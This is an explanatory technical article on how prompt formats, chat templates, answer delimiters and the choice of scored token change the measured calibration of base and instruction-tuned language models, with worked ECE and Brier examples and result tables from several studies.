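# How prompt formats and chat templates change the measured calibration of language models

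## How a prompt becomes a calibration score

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. If a language model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be right. The model is overconfident at that level if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are. Calibration matters because people and programs use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to an expert.

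Researchers usually report calibration as a single number for one model on one set of questions. To get that number, they have to write a prompt around each question, choose where in the output to read the model's confidence, and decide which answers count as right. Each of these choices can change the number.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Research on language models took its formal definition from earlier work on classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

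$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so no finite set of answers allows an exact check at every $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated model produces points on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin with three answers can look as important as a bin with three thousand.

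Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Ten invented answers in two bins are enough to illustrate the calculation, though far too few for a stable estimate.

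| Bin | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 to 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds four of the ten answers and contributes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The upper bin contributes 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14, so the ECE is 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18.

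The choice of bins changes the ECE. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops from 0.18 to 0.10, because underconfidence on the low-confidence answers cancels some of the overconfidence on the high-confidence ones. With two bins of five answers each, the ECE is 0.22. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original formulation of ECE left the binning ambiguous, and both equal-width and equal-count bins are in use. The treatment of the gap is not entirely standardized either. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes ECE as an average "(squared)" error, and squaring the two gaps in the table before averaging them would give 0.037 instead of 0.18.

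The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $z_i$ its outcome. The ten answers above score 0.254. Lower is better, but a perfectly calibrated model does not generally reach zero. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, explain that the score combines calibration error with sharpness, which is roughly how far the confidences move away from the middle and towards 0 or 1.

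A model can also have a low ECE when its confidences do not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. For the ten answers, that confidence would be 0.60. The ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.24, slightly better than before. The ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.65 for the original ten confidences and 0.5, the level expected by chance, for the constant ones.

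### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A base model has had only this training, on a very large body of text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions in conversation. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) divides this further training into two main stages. The model first learns from curated pairs of instructions and responses, then from pairs of responses in which one is preferable to the other. Some papers call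 an instruction-tuned model an aligned or post-trained model.

A base model isn't specifically trained to answer questions, so the prompt has to make an answer the likely continuation. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples (five in a five-shot prompt) before the question to show the model the task and the form an answer should take.

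### The same question in two formats

The prompt format is the fixed wording, layout, labels and punctuation around a question. In plain text, a zero-shot multiple-choice prompt might look like this:

```
The following is a multiple-choice question.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The last line is the answer delimiter, the string after which the researcher reads the answer. A model that has picked up the pattern will give most of its next-token probability to the four letters.

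An instruction-tuned model normally receives the question in a chat template, which puts special tokens and role markers around each message in a list and joins everything into one string. Each message has a role that identifies its speaker, usually system for general instructions, user for the person or assistant for the model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Here is the planet question again, with the pieces in the order the model receives them and the markers described in words.

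| Markers | Text |
|---|---|
| System role, opened and closed | Answer with the letter of one option. |
| User role, opened and closed | Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth |
| Assistant role, opened only | Answer: |

The researcher leaves the assistant message open so that the next token continues the reply. Hugging Face warns that without a marker to open the assistant message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, although some models' templates don't need this marker. In the table, the researcher has also written the first word of the reply, "Answer:", which is called prefilling. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also puts "Answer:" in the assistant message.

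Other software arranges the same material differently. According to the guide lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, which documents a program for running benchmarks, the program leaves "Answer:" at the end of the user's message by default, so the assistant marker comes between "Answer:" and the answer itself. The program also removes the space that it would put before the answer in plain text. In a few-shot prompt, it makes the solved examples look like earlier parts of a conversation by turning them into alternating user and assistant messages, unless the researcher switches this off.

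The markers also differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of tags, while Zephyr-7B uses a token for each role. Hugging Face cautions that the wrong markers can make such models perform drastically worse, and that repeating special tokens the template has already added often hurts performance too. So a prompt described as "with the chat template" could be any of several different strings, even for the same question.

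### Three ways to read a confidence

**Token confidence** is the probability the model assigns to the answer token, read from its output distribution. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model assigns 0.60 to B, 0.20 to the other three letters together and 0.20 to all remaining tokens. The raw confidence is 0.60. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) normalises raw confidence by dividing it by the total probability of the valid answers, which here gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Token confidence can be measured without asking the model how sure it is, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls probabilities of this kind the only confidence signal that exists by construction.

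The probability of an answer is easy to measure when the answer is a single letter. An answer of several tokens has a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities, which tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. Researchers often correct for length by taking $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Paraphrase is a harder problem, because a model may be certain of a fact and still divide its probability among many ways of wording it. Lin and colleagues point out that each wording can then have a low probability. Some commercial services also do not return token probabilities. Tian and colleagues handled this by drawing ten responses to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the share of the most common answer as an estimate of its probability.

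**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to "true" when the prompt asks whether a shown answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They first sample an answer from the model. A second prompt then repeats the question, shows the sampled text as a proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the probability of option A is the confidence. This avoids the paraphrase problem because the model judges one particular answer, and several differently worded answers can all be true. It also adds a second prompt with its own format and delimiter.

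P(True) has features of both other readouts, and papers classify it differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues group it with methods that use the model's output probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) groups it with methods in which a model rates or states its confidence, and contrasts these with token confidence.

**Verbalised confidence** is confidence that the model states as a number or a phrase. Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right. In their one-stage version, the model gives both in the same response. In the two-stage version, it gives the guess first, and they ask for the probability in a second round. In other variants, they ask for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and keep the guess with the highest probability.

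To compute an ECE from phrases such as "likely", researchers must also choose how to convert them to numbers. Tian and colleagues use two conversions. The first takes the average values that 123 people gave such phrases in a survey, and the second takes the model's actual accuracy with each phrase on separate questions. The second makes a low ECE easier to reach, because each number already reflects how often the model was right when using that phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high".

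Verbalised confidence works with any model that produces text, including models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But the three readouts measure different properties of the same response, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that they are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

### Top-answer and all-options ECE

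For a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to every option, and researchers have to decide which probabilities to include in the calculation. Top-answer ECE uses only the probability of the chosen answer, so each question supplies one confidence and one outcome. All-options ECE uses every option's probability, so a four-option question supplies four confidences, one for the correct option and three for wrong ones.

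Top-answer ECE and all-options ECE can differ by a factor of two on the same output. Suppose a model always gives 0.85 to its chosen option and 0.05 to each of the other three, and is right on 70% of the questions. Its top-answer ECE is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. For all-options ECE, a quarter of the probabilities are 0.85, again with a gap of 0.15, and the other three quarters are 0.05. The correct answer is among the three unchosen options on 30% of the questions, so each is correct 10% of the time on average, and the gap is 0.05. All-options ECE is therefore 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075.

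| Source | Confidences in the ECE | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Chosen answer | Equal width |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Chosen answer | Ten, equal count |
| He and colleagues | Chosen answer | Ten, "equal-sized" |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Every option | Ten, equal width |

Kadavath and colleagues include every answer option in their calibration charts but only the most probable one in their ECE values, which they note makes the ECE larger than it would otherwise be. Readers therefore can't work out the ECE by looking at the charts.

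An advantage of all-options ECE is that it also tests whether a model gives low confidence to wrong answers. It takes more work with P(True) and verbalised confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present each of the four options in turn and ask for a confidence in that one, so the four figures need not add up to 1. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related measure, static calibration error, which also covers every class but computes the error for each class separately before averaging. All-options ECE pools all the options into a single calculation.

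### The measurement chain

A calibration score is the result of a chain that runs from the prompt through the template, delimiter, readout and scorer to the metric. The prompt and template determine the model's input string. The delimiter marks where the answer begins, and the readout turns the model's output into a confidence. The scorer is the program that extracts an answer or a confidence from the output and marks the answer right or wrong. For the planet question, it only compares a letter with the key. Scoring free-text answers requires judging their meaning, and Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this because exact string matching would have rejected too many correct answers. The metric then reduces all the pairs of confidence and outcome to one number.

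ECE can change when any step changes confidence, accuracy or both. In the ten-answer example, if a new system prompt lowers the six high confidences by 0.10 without changing the answers, ECE falls from 0.18 to 0.12. If instead the scorer had wrongly rejected one of the answers at 0.90, correcting that mark would lower ECE to 0.08 with no change in the model's output. If a different template leads the model to get one more answer wrong in the upper bin, and average confidence there falls by as much as accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.73, ECE stays at 0.18 even though the model now answers only half of the questions correctly.

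## Format probability and answer probability

In the planet example, the model gave 0.20 of its next-token probability to tokens other than the four letters. This remainder covers replies that start in other ways, such as "Mercury" or "The planet closest to the Sun is". A different prompt format can move probability between these replies and the letters, which changes the probability of B even if its probability relative to the other letters stays the same. This is the main way format changes token confidence, and He and colleagues formalised it in 2023.

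### Splitting one probability into two

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a response and $F$ the format of a response, for example "starts with an option letter" or "starts with an explanation". Summing over all possible formats gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{F'} p(y \mid x, F')\, p(F' \mid x).$$

He and colleagues assume that each response has exactly one format. A reply of "B" then has zero probability under "starts with an explanation", and under every other format except its own. All but one of the terms in the sum are zero, which leaves

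$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer probability}} \times \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format probability}}.$$

The format probability is the total probability of all responses in the expected form. The answer probability is the chance of a particular answer given that the response takes that form. For the planet question, the format probability is 0.80 and the answer probability of B is 0.75.

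Researchers can easily satisfy the one-format assumption for complete responses by defining formats that don't overlap. This is harder when they read only one token, because the token "A" after "Answer:" might be the label of option A or the first word of "A planet this close to the Sun". He and colleagues avoid most of this ambiguity in one of their formats by putting the letters in brackets. Replies in other forms almost never start with "(", so the probability of "(" is a good estimate of the format probability.

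Raw confidence is the answer probability multiplied by the format probability, and normalised confidence is the answer probability alone. The chosen letter is the same in both cases, so accuracy is too. Because the format probability is at most 1, normalising never lowers confidence, so it can correct underconfidence but makes overconfidence worse. With four options, normalised confidence in the top letter can't fall below 0.25, whereas raw confidence can be close to zero.

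Several recent papers normalise the probabilities of the answer letters. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, gives base models a zero-shot prompt ending in "Answer:", takes the letters' probabilities from the 20 most probable next tokens, and rescales them to add up to 1.

### How normalising can reverse a comparison

Suppose that a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it each have the same confidence on every question, with these invented values:

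| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Format probability | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Answer probability | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Raw confidence | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| ECE with raw confidence | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Normalised confidence | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| ECE with normalised confidence | 0 | 0.25 |

When every answer has the same confidence, ECE is the gap between that confidence and accuracy. With raw confidence, ECE is 0.42 for the base model and 0.23 for the tuned one. Normalising the confidence reverses the ranking, with ECE at 0 for the base model and 0.25 for the tuned one. The Brier score ranking also reverses, from 0.42 for the base model and 0.26 for the tuned one to 0.24 and 0.27.

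Both comparisons use the same models and answers. The base model often starts its reply with something other than a letter, which lowers its raw confidence just as doubt about the answer would. With these numbers, the base model looks worse on raw confidence whenever its format probability is below 0.615.

A low format probability can also hide overconfidence. If the tuned model had a format probability of 0.74 instead of 0.98, its raw confidence would be 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.70. That equals its accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, even though its chosen answers would still get 0.95 of the probability on the letters and be right only 70% of the time.

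### Base and instruction-tuned Llama models

He and colleagues looked for these effects in Meta's Llama and Llama-2 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared Llama with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it, and Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat. They posed seven tasks as multiple-choice questions, including logical reasoning, the detection of toxic comments, the sentiment of film reviews, and MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects. They tested each model zero-shot and with five solved examples, and repeated the five-shot tests with different examples or, for MMLU, the same examples in a different order.

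They also used two choice formats. With "A", the model has to produce a letter straight after "Answer:". With "(A)", the prompt supplies the opening bracket by ending in "Answer: (". In both cases, they used the raw confidence of the most probable letter.

On MMLU, the base models were underconfident zero-shot with the "A" format and had high ECE. They assigned little total probability to the answer letters, so even the most probable letter had a low raw confidence. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the letters' total probability. Confidence rose with it, and ECE clearly fell.

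The bracket had a similar effect to the examples. By the chain rule, the probability of B after "Answer: (" is the probability of "(B" divided by the probability of "(". Putting the bracket in the prompt therefore removes most of the format probability from the score, much as normalising does. With the "(A)" format, the difference in ECE between zero-shot and five-shot prompts was much smaller.

The instruction-tuned models already tended to start their answers with a letter, so their format probability had less room to rise. They were overconfident in both choice formats, with and without examples, and five examples made little difference to their calibration. They were also overconfident in a conversation format, where examples had more effect.

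Averaged over tasks and choice formats, every instruction-tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. The difference in accuracy shrank or reversed as the models got larger, but the difference in ECE remained. However, on some tasks where the base models were underconfident zero-shot, the instruction-tuned models had the lower ECE. Raw confidence produces the same pattern in the invented example. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, this advantage disappeared when examples were added to the prompt.

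These 2023 results come from models that are now old, and they rely on raw confidence. They show that a low format probability can make a base model look badly calibrated, but not how often this happens with current models and prompts.

### Training on format and training on answers

A low format probability explains why the base models are underconfident. It can't explain why the tuned models are overconfident, because multiplying by a format probability only lowers confidence. Something in the further training must raise the answer probability of the chosen letter.

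He and colleagues tested models from two public training pipelines after each stage to see when this happens. AlpacaFarm starts from Llama 7B, and Zephyr from Mistral 7B. Both begin with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then train on preferences. In AlpacaFarm, confidence on MMLU rose at both stages. In Zephyr, it stayed the same during fine-tuning and rose sharply during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The fine-tuned Mistral model, before DPO, was the only tuned model that kept its base model's calibration.

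The probability of "(" also changed at every stage, so these pipelines can't isolate the effect of training on answers. He et al. therefore designed a simple task on which they could train the format and the answers separately. Each question specifies an English word, and the model must pick the option that corresponds to it. Llama 7B gets about 70% of these questions right zero-shot, which leaves room for improvement.

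They trained the model in six ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they calculated the loss on the bracket alone, on the letter alone, or on both. In DPO, they used pairs that differed only in format, with "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)", pairs that differed only in the letter, or pairs that differed in both. They then tested the models on MMLU, which they had not used for this training.

| Training | Target | Accuracy on the word task | Calibration on MMLU |
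|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning | Format | 63.5% | Close to the five-shot base model |
| Fine-tuning | Letter | 100% | Overconfident |
| Fine-tuning | Both | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO | Format | 95.8% | Close to the five-shot base model |
| DPO | Letter | 100% | Most overconfident |
| DPO | Both | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Training on the letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, although the word task provides no knowledge of MMLU subjects such as medicine and law. Training on format raised the probability of the bracket and left accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model with five examples. DPO on format was the only training method that both taught the model the word task and kept it calibrated. Fine-tuning on the bracket alone lowered accuracy on the task. He and colleagues suggest that the drop came from the small set of new parameters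 they added for training, which this scheme did not train to predict the right letter.

DPO on format raised accuracy from 70% to 96%, which is harder to explain because both responses in each pair contained the same letter. Plausibly, this happened because DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, so training towards "(A)" can raise the probability of A after the bracket as well as that of the bracket itself. If so, this scheme also trained the answer to some extent, and format and answer are less separate than they appear in the table.

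The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one artificial task, and He and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It is good evidence that training a model to choose answers on one task can make it overconfident on another, but it can't show how much of a commercial model's overconfidence has this cause. He and colleagues also say it is unclear how to control format and answers separately when responses are open-ended.

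### Are base models calibrated once the format is fixed?

The account so far also depends on the assumption that a base model's answer probabilities are well calibrated once its response takes the multiple-choice form. If they are not, raising the format probability could replace underconfidence with a different error.

He and colleagues support the assumption with their five-shot results. The examples bring the format probability close to 1, so raw confidence approximates the answer probability, and ECE is low. This reasoning treats the examples only as signals about format, with little effect on the answer probabilities. Llama-2 70B fitted the assumption most consistently across the seven tasks, and smaller base models fitted it less well.

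In earlier work, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated over lettered options and that calibration improved from zero-shot to five-shot prompts. They considered it crucial that the prompt list the options before the model chooses. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that listing the options also substantially increases format probability, the total probability the model assigns to them.

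However, examples probably do more than signal a format. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that miscalibration first increased as examples were added, then decreased. If examples only raised the format probability of an underconfident model, the first few should have reduced miscalibration.

A zero-shot test avoids this problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six newer base models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a plain MMLU prompt ending in "Answer:". All-options ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10. The instruction-tuned versions scored between 0.08 and 0.38 on the same prompt, and each was worse calibrated than its base model. The difference was small for Llama 3.1 70B (0.08, compared with 0.06 for the base model) and very large for Gemma 3 4B (0.38, compared with 0.06).

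These figures also limit how much probability the base models can have given to tokens other than the letters. Over all four options, average accuracy is always 0.25, and average raw confidence is a quarter of the average format probability $S$. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between these averages, so

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{all options}} \ge \frac{1 - S}{4}.$$

If the confidences are raw, the Qwen3 30B base model's ECE of 0.04 means its average format probability was at least 0.84. If they are normalised, format probability does not affect them. In either case, the low ECE is good evidence that this model's answer probabilities are close to calibrated on MMLU.

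Other prompts leave much more probability outside the letters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried four prompts, each with three solved examples, on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. (A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers.) They measured the average total probability of the four letters:

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
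|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" in bold | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, then "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instructions, then "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Instructions, then an answer tag | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Three examples were not enough to make the models answer reliably in the expected format. The prompt that worked best for the instruction-tuned models gave the base models a format probability of only 0.24, and the one that worked best for the base models reduced the instruction-tuned models' format probability to 0.36. A comparison of raw confidences could therefore favour either group, depending on the prompt.

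Müller and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it had the highest average over the three groups. They found that raw confidence was misleading because the total probability of the answer letters depended mostly on whether the model had picked up the task. They had thought that raw probabilities might let a model express general uncertainty. Normalising the probabilities clearly improved the calibration of the Mistral Small 3.1 base model across their datasets.

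Most instruction-tuned models remained poorly calibrated after normalising. Many still gave nearly all the probability to one letter, although the Mistral models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 left more on the alternatives. ECE was substantially higher on mathematics and graduate-level science questions than on MMLU, so good calibration on MMLU is weak evidence of good calibration on harder reasoning tasks.

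Studies that measure confidence over the answer options mostly find base models better calibrated than tuned ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models from four newer families on MMLU and found the tuned models consistently overconfident. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes base models as "generally" better calibrated on medical exam questions, where the tuned Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.23 and the tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.50. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that instruction tuning increased confidence in the answer in three further pairs of models, with only limited changes in accuracy.

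The 2025 study also tests the base model's calibration indirectly, by rescaling a tuned model's confidences to match those of its base model. The method uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer, and it needs no answer key. It lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B Instruct on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, while the same kind of rescaling fitted to the correct answers lowered it to 0.098. Matching a badly calibrated base model probably would not work this well. He and colleagues had already used a similar method on Llama-2-Chat 70B, with five questions per task, and it improved calibration on all seven tasks.

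The evidence therefore supports the assumption for many base models on factual multiple-choice questions, but only when the letters have enough probability to compare. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured the total probability of the valid options in eight pairs of base and tuned models. On sentences about drawing a coloured marble from a bag, the valid colours had a total probability of 0.30 to 0.54 in the base models and 0.54 to 1.00 in the tuned ones. When the task was to pick a number from a range, the total in the base models was 0.82 to 0.96. Lovering and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that probabilities match the odds in the text, so their study does not test the assumption about accuracy. They warn that when the total is around 0.30, it is unclear whether a model has captured the intended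 relationship between the text and the options.

Normalising the probabilities of the answer letters makes them add up to 1 even when their total is tiny, so it can't settle that doubt. Müller and colleagues had to leave the Gemma 3 27B base model out of their token-confidence experiment because no answer letter appeared among its 20 most probable tokens under any of the four prompts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same base model with their plain zero-shot prompt and measured an accuracy of 73% and an all-options ECE of 0.10.

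## The answer delimiter and the token that is scored

Normalising removes the format probability from a confidence, but the result still depends on which tokens the researcher compares. Many vocabularies contain two tokens for the letter D, one with a leading space and one without. A researcher who reads the answer after "Answer:" has to choose between them, and the choice can change ECE several-fold.

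### Two tokens for one letter

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. In English text, it usually puts a space in the same token as the word that follows. Llama 3.1's tokeniser splits "Answer: D" into "Answer", ":" and " D". The researcher can end the prompt on either side of the space:

| Prompt ends with | Last tokens of the prompt | Token scored | Token number in Llama 3.1 |
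|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | "Answer", ":" | " D" | 423 |
| "Answer: " | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" | 35 |

Both rows have the same text, but in the second row the space is a separate token. This changes both the model's input and the token whose probability the researcher reads.

For a model that worked on single characters, this choice would not affect normalised confidence. If $s$ is the prompt up to the colon and ␣ is the space, the chain rule gives

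$$p(␣D \mid s) = p(␣ \mid s)\; p(D \mid s␣).$$

The factor $p(␣ \mid s)$ is the same for all four letters, so it cancels when the researcher divides each letter's probability by the total for all four. A model that works on tokens computes the probabilities of " D" and "D" from different inputs, so the two sets of normalised probabilities can differ.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) gives one argument for scoring the answer letter alone ("D") and another for scoring it with the preceding space (" D"). The letter alone is the same token that labels the option in the prompt, as in "D. Earth". The letter with the space is the token that the tokeniser would produce from the complete text. The paper that introduced MMLU scores the space with the letter, while several later studies leave the space in the prompt. Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation program, uses different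 conventions for different datasets.

lm-evaluation-harness drops the space before the answer when a researcher applies a chat template, so it scores " B" in plain text and "B" in a template. *Chat Template Delimiter Handling Update* attributes this to chat models having their own spacing conventions. A researcher who compares a model with and without its template therefore changes the scored token as well as the prompt format.

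### The effect of one space in 15 models

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense tested both choices on 15 open-weight models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters, using the 14,042 MMLU test questions. They normalised the probabilities of the letters and calculated top-answer ECE with ten equal-width bins. They used a paired bootstrap to test whether a reduction in ECE was significant, repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating both ECEs on each sample. For the four instruction-tuned models, they used a chat template with "Answer:" at the start of the assistant message.

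The table gives their zero-shot results in percent, so an ECE of 7.40 corresponds to 0.074 on the scale used so far.

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, " D" | Significant ECE reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25 | 38.88 | 2.16 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28 | 68.73 | 4.19 | 3.77 | Yes |
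| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | 76.64 | 1.47 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 | 2.18 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 59.70 | 60.05 | 12.83 | 11.98 | Yes |
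| Mistral Small 24B | 77.28 | 77.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38 | 70.99 | 2.88 | 3.05 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 | No |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 | Yes |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 | Yes |

Scoring the space with the letter lowered ECE in 12 of the 15 models, and 10 of these reductions were significant. The median change was a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, so the several-fold reductions in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B are not typical in absolute size. An ECE of 0.50 is about as low as this test can measure, because with ten bins and 14,042 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several tenths of a percentage point by chance.

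ECE rose in the other three models. The increase was largest in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 3.91 to 4.87, and negligible in Gemma 3 4B Instruct, whose ECE of about 20 clearly has another cause. GPT Neo's accuracy is at the level of guessing, so its large improvement in ECE only means that its confidence moved closer to 25%.

Accuracy rose in all 15 models, significantly in 13. The most accurate model changed from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The calibration ranking changed more. Llama 3.1 8B went from the seventh-lowest ECE to the lowest, although its lead over Mistral 7B was only 0.01 points.

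The effect on Llama 3.1 8B persisted with other prompts. With five solved examples, tokenised like the scored answer, ECE was 2.24 for "D" and 0.37 for " D". When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, ECE was 6.36 for "D" and 3.75 for " D", and the difference in accuracy (69.64% and 70.11%) was no longer significant. Reasoning made the model more accurate than in the zero-shot test but worse calibrated with either token. On versions of MMLU in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese, ECE was between 3.4 and 7.2 for "D" and between 1.1 and 2.1 for " D".

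Including the space also usually lowered ECE on five other datasets (ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA). Gemma 3 4B's ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 15.0 to 10.1, but Llama 2 7B's on ARC Easy rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The largest gain in accuracy was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. Small differences in ECE are less reliable on these datasets because most are much smaller than MMLU, and OpenbookQA has only 500 test questions.

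### Option labels, order and layout

*Mind the Gap* also reports how Llama 3.1 8B performed on MMLU when the prompt presented the options differently:

| Prompt | Accuracy, no space | Accuracy, with space | ECE, no space | ECE, with space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Labels in brackets, "(A)" | 62.07 | 64.18 | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.21 | 62.21 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
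| Space before each label in the list | 61.89 | 63.25 | 1.86 | 0.74 |
| Options before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 | 6.82 | 2.74 |
| Shuffled options, average of five orders | 61.53 | 63.37 | 2.98 | 0.56 |

The space makes no difference with numbered options because Llama 3.1's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit. Both versions of the prompt therefore produce the same tokens, so this row is a useful check on the others.

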